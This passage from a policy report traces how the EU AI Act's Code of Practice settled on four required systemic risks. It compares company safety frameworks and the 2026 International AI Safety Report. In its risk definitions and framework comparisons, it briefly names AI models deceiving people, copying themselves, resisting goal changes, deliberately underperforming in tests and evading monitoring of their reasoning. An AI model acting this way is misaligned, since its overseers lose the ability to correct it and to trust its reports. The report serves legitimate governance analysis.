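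*Feedback to third draft of the AI Act’s Code of Practice* (2025), from the European consumer organisation BEUC, followed on 1 April. BEUC thanked the Chairs for being open and constructive, but named the list of risks as one of the draft's two main problems. It accepted that the AI Act limited what the Code could do, but argued that the law left "ample margin" for stronger consumer protection. CAIDP had asked after each of the earlier drafts for large-scale violations of fundamental rights to go on the list. It now told the AI Office that the text was moving further from the spirit of the Act.

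These protests were not fully independent of one another. CDT signed the joint letter and employed Laura Lazaro Cabrera, who wrote the article with Caroli and David Evan Harris. Harris also signed the joint letter, and Caroli had advised Benifei for ten years. The joint letter cited the negotiators' letter to support its reading, and the article then cited both. The agreement among the negotiators is stronger evidence, because they came from rival political groups and had bargained against one another over the same text. But the eight negotiators were describing in 2025 what they had meant in 2023, and the governments that had also approved the Act did not sign their letter.

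Hugging Face, by contrast, argued on 13 March that the list was still too long, and that only cyber offence was concrete enough for companies to measure. It called loss of control "closer to a science-fiction scenario" than to a plausible hazard, and quoted a study that found no immediate risk from language models in biology. It asked the Chairs to move CBRN, manipulation and loss of control to the secondary list, at least until the first review in two years, which would have left cyber offence as the only required risk.

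The biology experiments that Bengio and his co-authors had described in January were already less reassuring than Hugging Face suggested. Hugging Face was more persuasive about cost, arguing that well-funded companies could produce results that looked relevant to a vague risk, while small developers who relied on open, shared methods could not. It also doubted that only 5 to 15 companies would be affected, since small teams were increasingly building models that matched the best.

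The critics agreed that the Chairs had chosen the wrong risks but disagreed on the remedy. A list that satisfied both CDT and Hugging Face would have restored discrimination, kept cyber offence and dropped most of the other risks the Chairs had selected. Küsters, who had praised the second draft, wrote in *Feedback on the Third Draft of the GPAI CoP* that the Chairs had watered down the list and were largely "codifying the current practices of large American technology companies". Hugging Face had voiced a similar suspicion in November, that the drafters were following the habits of large developers.

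### Pressure on the drafters

Many critics thought politics explained the change better than law did. In February, the American vice-president, JD Vance, had warned European governments at the Paris summit that "tightening the screws" on American technology companies would be a "terrible mistake". Benifei told Meyer he believed the United States was applying pressure, and that it would be "very naive" to expect concessions to satisfy the Trump administration. The signatories of the joint letter feared instead that the Chairs were under great pressure to shrink the Code so that as many companies as possible would sign it.

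According to Lazaro Cabrera and colleagues, one speaker at a workshop for civil society groups on 24 March said that the drafters needed to reduce the demands on AI companies so that Europe would not miss out on innovation. The Chatham House rule prevented them from naming the speaker, but they went on to quote from "their commentary on the latest draft", which suggests that the speaker was one of the drafters. If so, the choice of risks was partly a judgement about economic policy, a reason the Chairs did not give in the draft. But this is a paraphrase by opponents of the draft, and the remark may have been about the whole safety chapter.

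The timing is evidence against the claim that Washington forced discrimination off the list. According to the model providers, the Chairs had already raised the possibility of removing it in their feedback form on the second draft. Comments on that draft closed on 15 January 2025, five days before Donald Trump returned to office and almost four weeks before Vance's speech. The companies' position paper did not introduce the idea either, since it came out in February, although providers had been meeting the drafters privately since October. Pressure from either source could still have helped settle the question, which the Chairs had left open.

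The argument about other laws also predated the Code. In an undated appeal, apparently written while lawmakers were still negotiating the AI Act, the campaign group Avaaz accused technology companies of claiming that other EU rules would protect people's rights. The Chairs may have found the argument convincing on its merits, but companies had reason to welcome it.

The Chairs received 336 replies to their survey on the second draft. In the next draft, they cited this feedback as a reason for restoring the name "loss of control" and making tiers optional for other risks, but they did not say who had asked them to move discrimination.

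Some press coverage also blurred who was responsible for the draft. DutchNews' *MEPs warn Brussels on watering down AI risk regulations* (2025) described it as the Commission's change of heart, although the independent experts had written it. In the same report, Kim van Sparrentak, a Green member of Parliament who had signed the negotiators' letter, objected to "a complex maze of additional narrowing criteria". The Commission would later have to approve the code, so the negotiators asked Virkkunen to reject any version that failed to protect fundamental rights and democracy.

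The Commission told Meyer that it would not take a position until the final draft. Teresa Ribera, the competition commissioner, had insisted that the EU could not bargain over human rights or democracy to please the United States. Marietje Schaake, one of the Chairs and a former member of Parliament, spoke approvingly of what the negotiators had written about the law's scope.

Benifei met the AI Office's experts on the day the letter went out and came away hopeful that they would reverse the changes. The groups at the civil society workshop had heard that only minor changes were still possible, and BEUC also expected little room for substantial ones. The final text, as reproduced by Zacherl (2025) in *Code of Practice*, kept the same four risks compulsory, though the entry on manipulation again mentioned democratic processes.

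## The final EU list of four risks, July 2025

The final Code, published on 10 July 2025, kept the four required risks of the March draft. Discrimination, privacy and sexual images stayed off the required list. But the drafters rewrote some definitions and changed how a company must look for other risks. They also cut the number of safety commitments from 16, by the European Commission's count in March, to 10.

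*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, requires every signatory to include the four "specified" risks in Appendix 1.4 on its list of systemic risks, whatever its model is like (Measure 2.1). The company also draws up a list of other possible risks, examines them and decides which are systemic as the AI Act defines the term.

### The four required risks

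- CBRN covers attacks and accidents with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons or materials. A model poses this risk if it makes it significantly easier for malicious people to obtain, make or use them, or significantly increases the damage they could do.
- Loss of control means that humans can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. Possible causes include a model that deceives people, copies itself, resists changes to its goals or builds other AI systems on its own.
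- Cyber offence means enabling large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks, for example by finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities automatically. Attacks on critical infrastructure are included.
- Harmful manipulation is the strategic distortion of what people believe or do, through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting. The targets have to be large populations or people who make high-stakes decisions.

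The March definition of loss of control covered only autonomous models, and only if the result might be a large-scale threat or another systemic risk. The July version has neither condition, so it is considerably broader.

The drafters widened the manipulation entry in some ways and narrowed it in others. The July version covers distorted beliefs as well as distorted decisions, so it now includes a campaign that slowly erodes trust in journalism. It also states that manipulative capabilities could undermine democratic processes and fundamental rights.

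But the drafters removed large-scale fraud as an example, along with a rule of thumb that had put the burden of proof on the company. Under the draft the European Commission published in March, the risk existed unless the company could rule out, beyond reasonable doubt, that a product built on its model could use certain manipulative or deceptive techniques. Without that rule, a company has more room to conclude that its model poses little risk of manipulation.

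### How a company looks for other risks

The search for other risks starts from five broad types from the Act's definition of systemic risk: risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. Appendix 1.1 gives examples, including major accidents, discrimination, privacy, the environment, child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images. The July text added public mental health and concentration of power.

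In March, these examples were on a separate list "for potential consideration", which companies consulted "as appropriate". Under the final text, signatories "will draw upon" the examples when they compile their candidates. They also have to take account of three kinds of information:

- general evidence, which they might gather from research, incident databases or interviews with people whom models affect
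- what they know about their own model and similar ones, including serious incidents and near misses
- relevant information from the AI Office, the EU's scientific panel of independent experts or other bodies that the Office endorses for this purpose

The AI Office can therefore alert companies to a new danger without waiting for a revision of the Code, but it cannot add to the list of required risks this way.

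The company then examines the nature of each candidate. Appendix 1.2 lists three essential characteristics, which together restate the Act's definition:

1. The risk is specific to high-impact capabilities, meaning those of the most advanced models.
2. It has a significant impact on the EU market.
3. That impact can spread at scale across the value chain.

The drafters had left the third of these out of their criteria in both December and March. They also list six "contributing" characteristics:

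- the risk increases with a model's capabilities, or may emerge only in the most capable models
- it increases with the model's reach
- it can materialise faster than people can respond
- it can trigger other systemic risks or chain reactions
- it is very hard or impossible to reverse
- a few people or events can cause disproportionate harm

The first two were new, and they partly address CDT's criticism from the spring. CDT had argued that the drafters should consider the scale of a model's impact as well as its novel abilities, and had cited evidence that one kind of prejudice can grow as models get larger. Scale of impact and growth with capability now both count in favour of treating a risk as systemic. But by listing growth with capability separately, the drafters implied that it does not by itself make a risk "specific" to the most advanced models. The Code also doesn't specify how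 many contributing characteristics a risk should have or how much they matter.

Finally, the company considers possible sources of the risk. Appendix 1.3 lists capabilities, tendencies such as discriminatory bias, and circumstances such as the number of users. In July, the drafters added capabilities that could cause "persistent and serious infringement of fundamental rights". These sources help the company analyse a candidate risk, but they are not another test the risk has to pass.

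### Cyber offence and intimate images compared

A signatory releasing a new model that can write code and generate images starts with cyber offence on its list of risks. It cannot remove cyber offence by arguing about the legal definition of systemic risk. It has to carry out the full assessment, from attack scenarios and tests to a comparison with the limits in its safety framework.

The company can reduce this work if the model is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one on cyber offence. The new model must score no higher on relevant benchmarks, apart from negligible differences, and have no materially different attack scenario or other sign of greater danger. The company can then skip the independent external evaluation. Models released before the Code can serve as the comparison if the company knows enough about them and has no reason to think their risks are unacceptable.

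Even then, the company has to decide whether the risk is acceptable. If it isn't, the company must hold back, restrict or withdraw the model, add safeguards, and repeat the assessment. If the company releases the model, it has to keep monitoring it.

NCII takes the other route, and the company may stop at any of four points:

1. **Drawing up the candidates.** The company has to consider NCII because it is one of the examples, but can leave it out if its model could not plausibly contribute to the harm. A text-only model would have a better case for this than an image generator.
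2. **Specific to high-impact capabilities.** People can make these images with much weaker models, so this is the easiest place to stop. To continue, the company would have to accept that the best models add something important, such as video realistic enough to pass as genuine.
3. **Significant impact.** Harm to fundamental rights counts, but a company with few users could argue that the overall effect would be small.
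4. **Spread across the value chain.** If other firms can build image apps on the model, the harm can clearly spread. A company that offers the model only in its own app has a better argument for stopping.

NCII has most of the contributing characteristics. An image can spread within minutes and be almost impossible to remove, one person can target many victims, and a model with more users can produce more images. But these characteristics cannot make up for a missing essential one, so a company that reads "specific" strictly will probably stop at the second point.

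The company then does not have to write scenarios or run tests for NCII. It has to describe its search for other risks in a report to the AI Office, but Measure 7.3 does not explicitly require it to explain why it rejected each candidate. If people later use the model to make such images, the company must consider relevant information about this in its next full assessment.

ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) describes this process as one that companies follow for each major decision, such as a release or a large training run. The Code is less demanding during training, when it requires lighter checks at points the company chooses. It requires a full assessment at least before release and under certain conditions afterwards.

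### What happens once a risk is on the list

If the company decides that NCII is a systemic risk of its model, it has to evaluate that risk as rigorously as cyber offence, because the testing rules in Appendix 3 don't distinguish between required and other risks. Evaluators have to try to bring out everything the model can do, and the drafters consider at least 20 business days appropriate for most evaluations. Independent experts also have to test the model, unless it is similarly safe or the company can't find qualified evaluators. The decision about whether a risk is systemic is therefore very important, since the Code has no intermediate level of modest testing for a risk that only partly fits the definition.

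The four required risks are treated differently from other risks when the company decides how much risk is acceptable. Under Measure 4.1, it must define measurable risk tiers for each of the four, based on the model's capabilities, and must include at least one tier that the model has not yet reached. For other risks, tiers are the default, but the company may use different criteria if tiers are unsuitable. For NCII, it might measure how often the model refuses requests for such images. Discrimination would also be hard to fit into capability tiers, because bias is a tendency rather than an ability.

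For risks with tiers, a company's safety framework has to describe the safeguards needed at each tier and estimate when its models will go beyond the highest tier they have reached so far. A company that uses other criteria for a risk also avoids this work.

The drafters changed the rule on tiers in every version after November. The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* required companies to set a tier at which each risk they identified would be unacceptable. The March draft required this only for the four selected risks. The July rule covers more risks than the March one, but companies no longer have to label any tier unacceptable. Instead, they have to explain how they use their tiers to judge whether a risk is acceptable. The red lines that CDT had valued are therefore less explicit.

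### Where each risk stood in the four drafts

In the table below, "required" means every signatory had to treat the risk as systemic. "Example" means the drafters named it among the other risks a company might identify. "Source" means they treated it only as a possible cause of other risks.

| Risk | November 2024 | December 2024 | March 2025 | July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBRN | Required | Required | Required | Required |
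| Cyber offence | Required | Required | Required | Required |
| Loss of control | Required | Required, as "loss of human oversight" | Required | Required |
| Manipulation | Required | Required | Required | Required |
| Discrimination | Required, if large-scale and illegal | Required, if large-scale and illegal | Example | Example |
| Automated AI research | Required | Source, and part of loss of human oversight | Source, and part of loss of control | Source, including of loss of control |
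| Privacy | Example | Example | Example | Example |
| CSAM and NCII | Absent, apart from an open question | Example | Example | Example |
| Environment | Example | Example | Example | Example |
| Non-human welfare | Absent | Example | Example | Example |
| Concentration of power | Absent | Absent | Absent | Example |

Every risk on the final required list was already on the November list, which the drafters had written in a few weeks. They later removed discrimination, merged automated AI research into loss of control, and put every new risk among the examples. Later consultation changed the definitions and the procedure for other risks, and it may have influenced which entries the drafters removed.

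Automated AI research has almost disappeared as a separate topic. The March entry on loss of control described research by autonomous models that could unpredictably produce dangerous new ones. The July entry mentions only "autonomously creating or improving AI models or AI systems", as one possible cause of losing control. A company whose model sped up research under close human supervision could reasonably conclude that the July entry didn't apply.

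None of the four lists mentions jobs, although after the first draft ALLAI asked for job displacement to be included. The final text mentions "economic security". A company could read that as including mass unemployment, but the company would then have to show that the risk was specific to the most advanced models.

### What the critics gained

Critics got more of what they wanted on democracy than on any other issue. In *Letter to Virkkunen about AI code* (2025), politicians who had negotiated the AI Act warned that providers might help foreign powers interfere in elections. Every signatory of the code now has to examine manipulation that could undermine democratic processes. The negotiators also worried about providers adopting "more extreme political positions". The new definition of manipulation might cover a company that deliberately gave its model a political slant, but the company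 would be assessing its own conduct.

Civil society groups also gained something on fundamental rights. Under the final text, a company must consider risks to rights when it looks for other systemic risks, and it should normally set tiers for any that it identifies. Under the March draft, it could treat the list of such risks as little more than background reading. CDT's *Joint Letter CSO CoP* (2025) had complained that the draft included rights only "on an informational basis" and that this made the Code a poor model for future technical standards. The July version is a better model because it sets out a procedure for dealing with these risks.

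But the groups did not get their main demand, that companies be required to assess discrimination, privacy, CSAM and NCII. A company still decides whether these risks are systemic, and the condition that worried CDT most, that a risk must be specific to high-impact capabilities, is now explicitly essential. The drafters also did not widen the scope of outside evaluations, so the evaluators a company hires have no duty to point out risks it has wrongly rejected.

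Critics who wanted a shorter list had less success. Hugging Face had asked the drafters to make only cyber offence compulsory, but they kept all four risks and broadened the definition of loss of control. Some model providers had lobbied against including discrimination, and the final list left it out.

### Reactions to the published text

The nine Chairs and Vice-Chairs responsible for the safety chapter issued a statement on the day of publication, which appears in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, an online edition of the text. They called their work "the best framework of its kind in the world", while acknowledging "difficult trade-offs" and "challenging legal constraints". They did not explain their decision on any individual risk, and Appendix 1 no longer had the notes on changes from the earlier drafts.

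In their view, the core of the Act's definition is that a risk must be specific to the most advanced capabilities, and they asked the Commission to publish enforcement priorities stating that the obligations apply only to such risks. This is nearly the opposite of what CDT and the Act's negotiators had requested. If the Commission agreed, companies could more easily reject discrimination or NCII as systemic risks, even though the Code lists both as examples.

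The Chairs had a practical reason to want narrow obligations. They had written the chapter for about 5 to 15 providers, but cited estimates that hundreds of models would cross the Act's computing threshold within a few years. A long list of compulsory risks would be much harder to justify for a small company that had just crossed it. The Chairs therefore wanted the Commission to update the threshold or make it easier for companies to show that a model did not belong in the systemic-risk category.

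On a strict reading, however, a risk is no longer specific to the most advanced models once the ability it depends on becomes common, and a company could then drop it from its own list of other risks. But the four required risks would stay until someone revised the Code, even if ordinary models could pose them too.

The Chairs also doubted that the AI Office could keep up with new dangers. They praised its staff but wrote that nobody there had the job of following developments in the most advanced AI, because everyone was busy with urgent deadlines. They recommended a foresight unit and a safety unit of 100 people. This matters for the open part of the list because the Office can alert companies only to new risks that it notices itself.

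CSET was also favourable, calling the safety chapter "the clearest articulation to date" of how the EU expects developers to test and secure their models. It thought the chapter might show which norms will shape global expectations. Küsters had complained in the spring that the drafters were largely codifying what big American companies already did. That complaint still applies to the choice of risks, because the four risks resemble those developers had already chosen to study.

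The Chairs had asked for regular reviews and, in rare cases, emergency updates. The European Commission promised that the AI Office would review the Code at least every two years, and said the Office might update it if the risks changed. The Commission did not commit to an emergency procedure, so anyone who wanted to add a fifth required risk might have to wait until 2027.

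## Which risks company safety frameworks cover, 2024–2026

The Seoul commitments required companies to publish safety frameworks but let each company choose its own severe risks. Most chose weapons and hacking. When METR compared the twelve published frameworks in December 2025, only two covered manipulation and only two covered any harm to people's rights. OpenAI and Anthropic now each have a second framework, written to meet legal requirements, that covers all four risks required by the EU Code, but their voluntary policies still leave out manipulation.

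### What the twelve frameworks cover

METR listed each framework's "threat models", the plausible ways a model could cause catastrophic harm. The table below groups them by risk.

| Risk | Frameworks | Companies |
|---|---|---|
| Biological or chemical weapons | 11 | All except Cohere |
| Cyber offence | 11 | All except Naver, though Cohere mentions only malware and insecure code |
| Automated AI research | 6 | Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Magic, Microsoft, OpenAI |
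| Loss of control | 3 to 5 | Google DeepMind, Naver and xAI; arguably Magic and Microsoft |
| Manipulation | 2 | Google DeepMind, Nvidia |
| Harm to rights | 2 | Cohere, Nvidia |

The number of frameworks that cover loss of control depends on the definition. Naver and xAI use that term, and Google DeepMind covers "misalignment", in which a model pursues goals that its developers did not intend. Magic and Microsoft cover abilities that could lead to a loss of control, such as a model copying itself or working with great autonomy.

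Half of the companies treat automated AI research as a separate risk, which the EU's drafters stopped doing in December 2024. The EU list includes nuclear and radiological weapons, but only six of the eleven company frameworks that cover biological or chemical weapons also include those two.

Cohere's framework covers child sexual exploitation and outputs that lead to illegal discrimination, and Nvidia's covers unlawful discrimination "at-scale". Campaigners wanted the EU to make companies assess harms like these. But METR found no capability thresholds in either framework, so neither company has said how capable a model must be before it needs stronger safeguards.

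Nvidia's four named risks are cyber offence, CBRN, persuasion and manipulation, and unlawful discrimination at scale. They closely match four of the six risks in the EU Code's first draft of November 2024. Nvidia may have borrowed them from the draft and kept discrimination after the EU's drafters removed it from their required list.

Companies may still work on risks that their frameworks leave out. Anthropic studies discrimination, child safety and election integrity outside its main safety policy, and Google has other "AI responsibility" practices for risks beyond the severe ones. But a safety framework is supposed to set limits in advance, whereas a company can study discrimination without deciding how much of it would stop a release.

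### One risk, several limits

Two companies can cover the same risk and still disagree about when a model is dangerous. For biological weapons, their judgment depends largely on what they compare the model with.

OpenAI's main threshold is whether a model gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework used a baseline without generative AI. Meta's thresholds depend on whether its model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario.

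Suppose a new model gives a novice excellent advice on making a weapon, but three rival models already give the same advice. The new model could cross OpenAI's threshold, because nobody had such help in 2021, but it might not cross Meta's, because the novice could use a rival model instead. Meta focuses on the difference one release makes. If every company did the same, each could excuse its own model by pointing to the others.

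Google takes rivals into account after its own model crosses a threshold. Under Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), such a model may still be acceptable if similarly capable models are already public and have few safeguards, because releasing it would probably add little risk.

### Who kept the Seoul promise

Companies were supposed to publish their frameworks before the Paris summit of 10 and 11 February 2025. Eight of the twenty signatories had still not published a framework for severe risks when METR compiled *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, its running list of company policies. Six had published nothing: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. IBM had only summarised its existing governance practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices.

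Nine of the eleven American signatories published a framework, compared with three of the nine from elsewhere (Cohere, G42 and Naver). None of the three Chinese signatories did. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) also listed no framework for Zhipu, by then called Z.ai. Mistral, the only signatory based in the EU, did not publish one either, although its home country, France, hosted the summit that served as the deadline.

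Some companies met the deadline easily because they had started before the Seoul summit. Anthropic and OpenAI published their first policies in 2023, and Google DeepMind followed on 17 May 2024, four days before the companies made their pledges. METR compared a version of xAI's framework dated 20 August 2025, six months after the deadline, but that version updated an earlier text.

The pledge also covered thresholds and when to hold back a model. METR found capability thresholds in nine of the twelve frameworks, all but those of Cohere, Naver and Nvidia. The Seoul text also allows other kinds of thresholds, such as estimates of risk, so those three companies may still have kept the pledge. METR found conditions for halting deployment in nine frameworks and for halting development in eight. Cohere's framework had neither, which is harder to reconcile with the pledge.

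In February 2026, Anthropic weakened its commitment to reduce the risks from its own models to acceptable levels whatever its competitors did. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates the company's own plans from more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic "cannot commit to following" alone. Anthropic argues that if one careful developer paused while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace and the world could end up less safe. In April, Anthropic clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it thought this appropriate.

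The reasoning is plausible, but the Seoul promise not to develop or deploy an intolerably risky model made no exception for competition. Companies may change their approach if they explain why, as Anthropic did. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* judged it better to be honest about the constraints than to retain commitments the company would not follow in practice. It added that the overall effect would depend on how Anthropic carried out the changes and how other companies reacted.

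### The frameworks in late 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI each have two documents to read separately, a voluntary policy and a compliance framework. Anthropic still listed version 3.4 of its voluntary policy, from July 2026, as current on 2 December 2026. OpenAI's voluntary policy is its Preparedness Framework of April 2025, which it was still applying in August 2026. The last six rows of the table show the frameworks as METR recorded them in December 2025.

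| Framework | Biological and chemical weapons | Cyber offence | Automated AI research | Loss of control | Manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, voluntary | Yes | No threshold | Yes | Yes, as misaligned AI | No |
| Anthropic, compliance | Yes | Yes | Not named | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI, voluntary | Yes | Yes | Yes | Under research | No |
| OpenAI, compliance | Yes | Yes | Part of loss of control | Yes | Yes, but without tiers |
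| Google DeepMind | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, as misalignment | Yes |
| Meta | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Microsoft | Yes | Yes | Part of autonomy | Partly, as autonomy | No |
| Amazon | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| xAI | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Naver (South Korea) | Yes | Not named | No | Yes | No |
| G42 (United Arab Emirates) | Biological only | Yes | No | No | No |

None of these frameworks has harm to rights as a separate category.

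Anthropic's voluntary policy has become narrower. METR listed CBRN weapons, cyber operations and automated AI research as the risks covered by the 2025 version. The current version has thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and automated research, but none for cyber offence or for nuclear and radiological weapons. Anthropic wants the policy to focus on the catastrophic risks it prioritises most, and deals with other legal requirements in separate documents. It still assesses cyber risks under its compliance framework and other programmes.

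Anthropic's threshold for automated research shows how high a voluntary limit can be. A model reaches the threshold if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly because of automation, and seems likely to accelerate further. By then, the dangers the threshold is meant to warn of could be very close. Anthropic acknowledges that earlier or more easily measured thresholds might be sensible.

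### OpenAI drops persuasion, Google adds manipulation

In April 2025, OpenAI stopped specifically evaluating models for persuasive ability, which it had previously tracked as a risk. Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025) noted that recent models had already reached "medium" risk in this area. According to Fortune (2025), OpenAI had previously said it would not release any model that posed more than a medium risk, a rule that might have prevented the release of a more persuasive model. The change removed that possible obstacle, though there is no evidence that this was why OpenAI made it.

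OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* explained the rewrite as a "sharper focus on the specific risks that matter most". According to The Decoder, a danger now had to be plausible, measurable, severe, novel, and either immediate or irreversible to qualify. The remaining tracked categories in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) were biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI put several loss-of-control dangers, such as models copying themselves or deliberately underperforming in tests, in a separate group for further research.

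Fortune reported that some experts praised the clearer categories and the greater attention to self-copying and evasion of safeguards, while others, including the former OpenAI employee Steven Adler, had concerns. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger thezvi objected that OpenAI was downgrading and excluding "key risk areas", but said some of his criticisms also applied to other companies.

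Google did the opposite five months later, adding "harmful manipulation" to its framework on 22 September 2025, according to Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025). The entry covered the misuse of powerful manipulative abilities to change beliefs and behaviour "systematically and substantially" in certain high-stakes settings. A Google DeepMind representative told Axios that the company had developed new evaluations with human participants for this risk.

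The two companies seem to disagree about whether tests before release are useful. In May 2026, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* argued that monitoring after release dealt better with many manipulation risks, such as influence operations. The argument has some merit, because the success of a propaganda campaign depends on how many accounts spread it and who sees it, which a test of one conversation can't show. But a test can still show whether a model is unusually persuasive, which a company relying only on monitoring would learn after releasing it.

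### Whether the EU list changed what companies test

Most of the overlap between the EU list and company frameworks is weak evidence that the EU influenced the companies. Companies had begun testing their models for weapons and hacking risks before the Code existed, and GovAI describes their frameworks as a foundation for the EU AI Act and for similar laws in California and New York. The Code's drafters had also said they wanted to build on what companies were already doing.

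Manipulation is a better test. Few companies covered it before the Code appeared in July 2025, and OpenAI had dropped it three months earlier.

METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), last updated that November, covers all four EU risks, but it is a template written from the perspective of a hypothetical developer and doesn't show that a real company has adopted them. Developers may copy it freely, though METR states that it does not believe the template reduces risks to acceptable levels.

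OpenAI's compliance framework of 28 May 2026 lists the EU's four risks. It serves both as the public summary of the safety framework that the Code requires and as OpenAI's framework under California's law on frontier AI. Its definition of CBRN risks matches the EU's almost word for word, including the references to attacks "or accidents" and to "significantly lowering the barriers to entry".

OpenAI changed the definition of manipulation more. The EU entry covers distorted beliefs and behaviour, and mentions democratic processes and fundamental rights. OpenAI's definition refers to distorted behaviour and leaves out fundamental rights. But its examples include election interference and coordinated campaigns to manipulate public opinion or undermine democratic processes, so the practical difference may be small.

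Listing manipulation as a systemic risk changed little about how OpenAI tests its models before release. The company estimates the probability and severity of harm for the other three listed risks, but calls its approach to manipulation "exploratory" and gives no tiers for it. The Code requires measurable tiers for all four. OpenAI's public summary does not meet this requirement, though the version the company gives the AI Office may contain more.

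For biological and chemical weapons, OpenAI mostly renamed its existing limits. Its second and third tiers repeat the Preparedness Framework's "high" and "critical" thresholds nearly word for word. The category now includes nuclear and radiological weapons, but they appear in neither of these tiers. OpenAI explains that it cannot fully study nuclear weapons development without access to classified information, and that anyone trying to build a weapon would also need scarce materials and specialised equipment.

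The compliance framework adds three tiers for loss of control, covering how autonomous a model is and how well it can deceive people or evade monitoring. At the second tier, a model can reliably escape detection even when people monitor its written reasoning. The voluntary framework had left such dangers mostly to research. OpenAI still calls the tiers exploratory, apart from the part on self-improvement.

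The timing suggests that Anthropic added manipulation to its compliance framework because of the EU. When Anthropic announced the framework in December 2025, shortly before California's law took effect, it listed cyber offence, CBRN, sabotage and loss of control. By July 2026, a month before the EU's enforcement powers began, its description of the framework also included harmful manipulation. California's law is an unlikely explanation, because Anthropic had written the original framework for that law, unless the framework already covered manipulation and the first announcement left it out. Anthropic appears to have gone further than OpenAI, because it describes a tiered system for all the risks in the framework, but its voluntary policy still has no threshold for manipulation.

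Google made the change most likely to affect testing everywhere. It added manipulation to its one general framework, which applies to its most advanced models wherever people use them, and developed new evaluations. It did this about ten weeks after the Code came out, using the Code's exact term. The framework's 2026 version uses other EU language, including "high-impact capabilities" and models' "capabilities, propensities, and affordances". The last three terms also appear in the Code's instructions for identifying risks, as summarised in Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025).

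Even so, the Code may have affected the timing and the name more than the decision itself. The Google DeepMind representative told Axios that the company would "continue to track" manipulation, which suggests it was already working on the problem. Manipulation also gets less attention than some other risks in the 2026 version. That April, Google DeepMind introduced lower "tracked" levels to catch significant risks earlier, but only for CBRN and for automated research and misalignment.

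The frameworks of four other companies (Meta, xAI, Microsoft and Amazon) had no manipulation category when METR compared them in December 2025. Meta had updated its framework on 14 July, four days after the Code's publication, and xAI had released its own on 20 August.

For companies with two frameworks, the voluntary one still seems to matter more. OpenAI (2026) called the Preparedness Framework "the foundation" of its approach when it published the compliance document. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026), OpenAI announced that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in its forthcoming Astra model. It made that judgement under the Preparedness Framework, which requires safeguards at the critical level even during a model's development.

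## The second International AI Safety Report, February 2026

The second full edition of the International AI Safety Report, written by a team under Yoshua Bengio, came out on 3 February 2026, about two weeks before a summit in India. It has sections on eight risks, down from thirteen a year earlier. It drops six of the old sections, including those on bias, privacy and the environment, and adds one on human autonomy. The United States had a member on the Report's advisory panel for the first edition but did not support the second.

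### Which risks stayed

The page counts below are approximate and come from the two tables of contents.

| Section in January 2025 | What happened to it in February 2026 | Pages in 2025 | Pages in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake content that harms individuals | Kept, as "AI-generated content and criminal activity" | 5 | 5 |
| Manipulation of public opinion | Kept and widened, as "influence and manipulation" | 5 | 7 |
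| Cyber offence | Kept, as "cyberattacks" | 7 | 7 |
| Biological and chemical attacks | Kept | 9 | 7 |
| Reliability issues | Kept | 4 | 5 |
| Bias | Dropped | 8 | – |
| Loss of control | Kept, with one part moved to human autonomy | 10 | 8 |
| Labour market | Kept | 9 | 5 |
| Global divide in AI research and development | Dropped | 4 | – |
| Market concentration and single points of failure | Dropped | 5 | – |
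| Environment | Dropped | 11 | – |
| Privacy | Dropped | 5 | – |
| Copyright | Dropped | 5 | – |
| None | Human autonomy added | – | 7 |

The dropped sections filled about 38 of the 87 pages on individual risks in the 2025 report. Without them, the share of the pages on individual risks that covers cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, and loss of control rose from 30% to about 43%, although none of the three got more pages.

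The section on human autonomy covers people's ability to form their own views and act on them. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which doctors became about 6% worse at finding tumours without AI after several months of using it. They also discuss "AI companions", chatbots designed for emotional conversation, some of which have tens of millions of users. Some studies link heavy use to loneliness, while others find that chatbots reduce it. The January 2025 report had already covered part of this topic in its section on loss of control, which included a "passive" version in which people stop supervising AI systems because they trust them too much. The 2026 section on loss of control leaves this version out and refers readers to the autonomy section for similar scenarios.

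The 2026 report also widened the section on manipulation, which had been about public opinion in 2025, to include fraud, emotional dependence and chatbots that flatter their users. In one experiment, people's answers to trivia questions shifted by 17 percentage points after they talked to an AI system that was trying to persuade them, and by 9 points after talking to another person. Evidence from outside the laboratory was weaker. Only about 1% of the content that social media platforms flagged as misleading was AI-generated.

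The evidence on several other risks had become much stronger in a year. In 2025, the first International AI Safety Report found AI systems capable of hacking tasks of low and medium complexity. The second report cited a competition in which an AI agent found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software, placing it in the top 5% of more than 400 mostly human teams. On biology, OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of experts at troubleshooting virology laboratory procedures. The evidence on jobs was mixed. Studies in Denmark and the United States found no effect on overall employment, but others found fewer jobs for young workers in the occupations most exposed to AI.

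The report still covers parts of the dropped subjects in other sections. The section on jobs mentions inequality between countries, and the one on reliability includes an example of biased medical information. Energy use, which the 2025 edition discussed as an environmental harm, now appears mainly as a possible obstacle to training larger models.

### Why the scope became narrower

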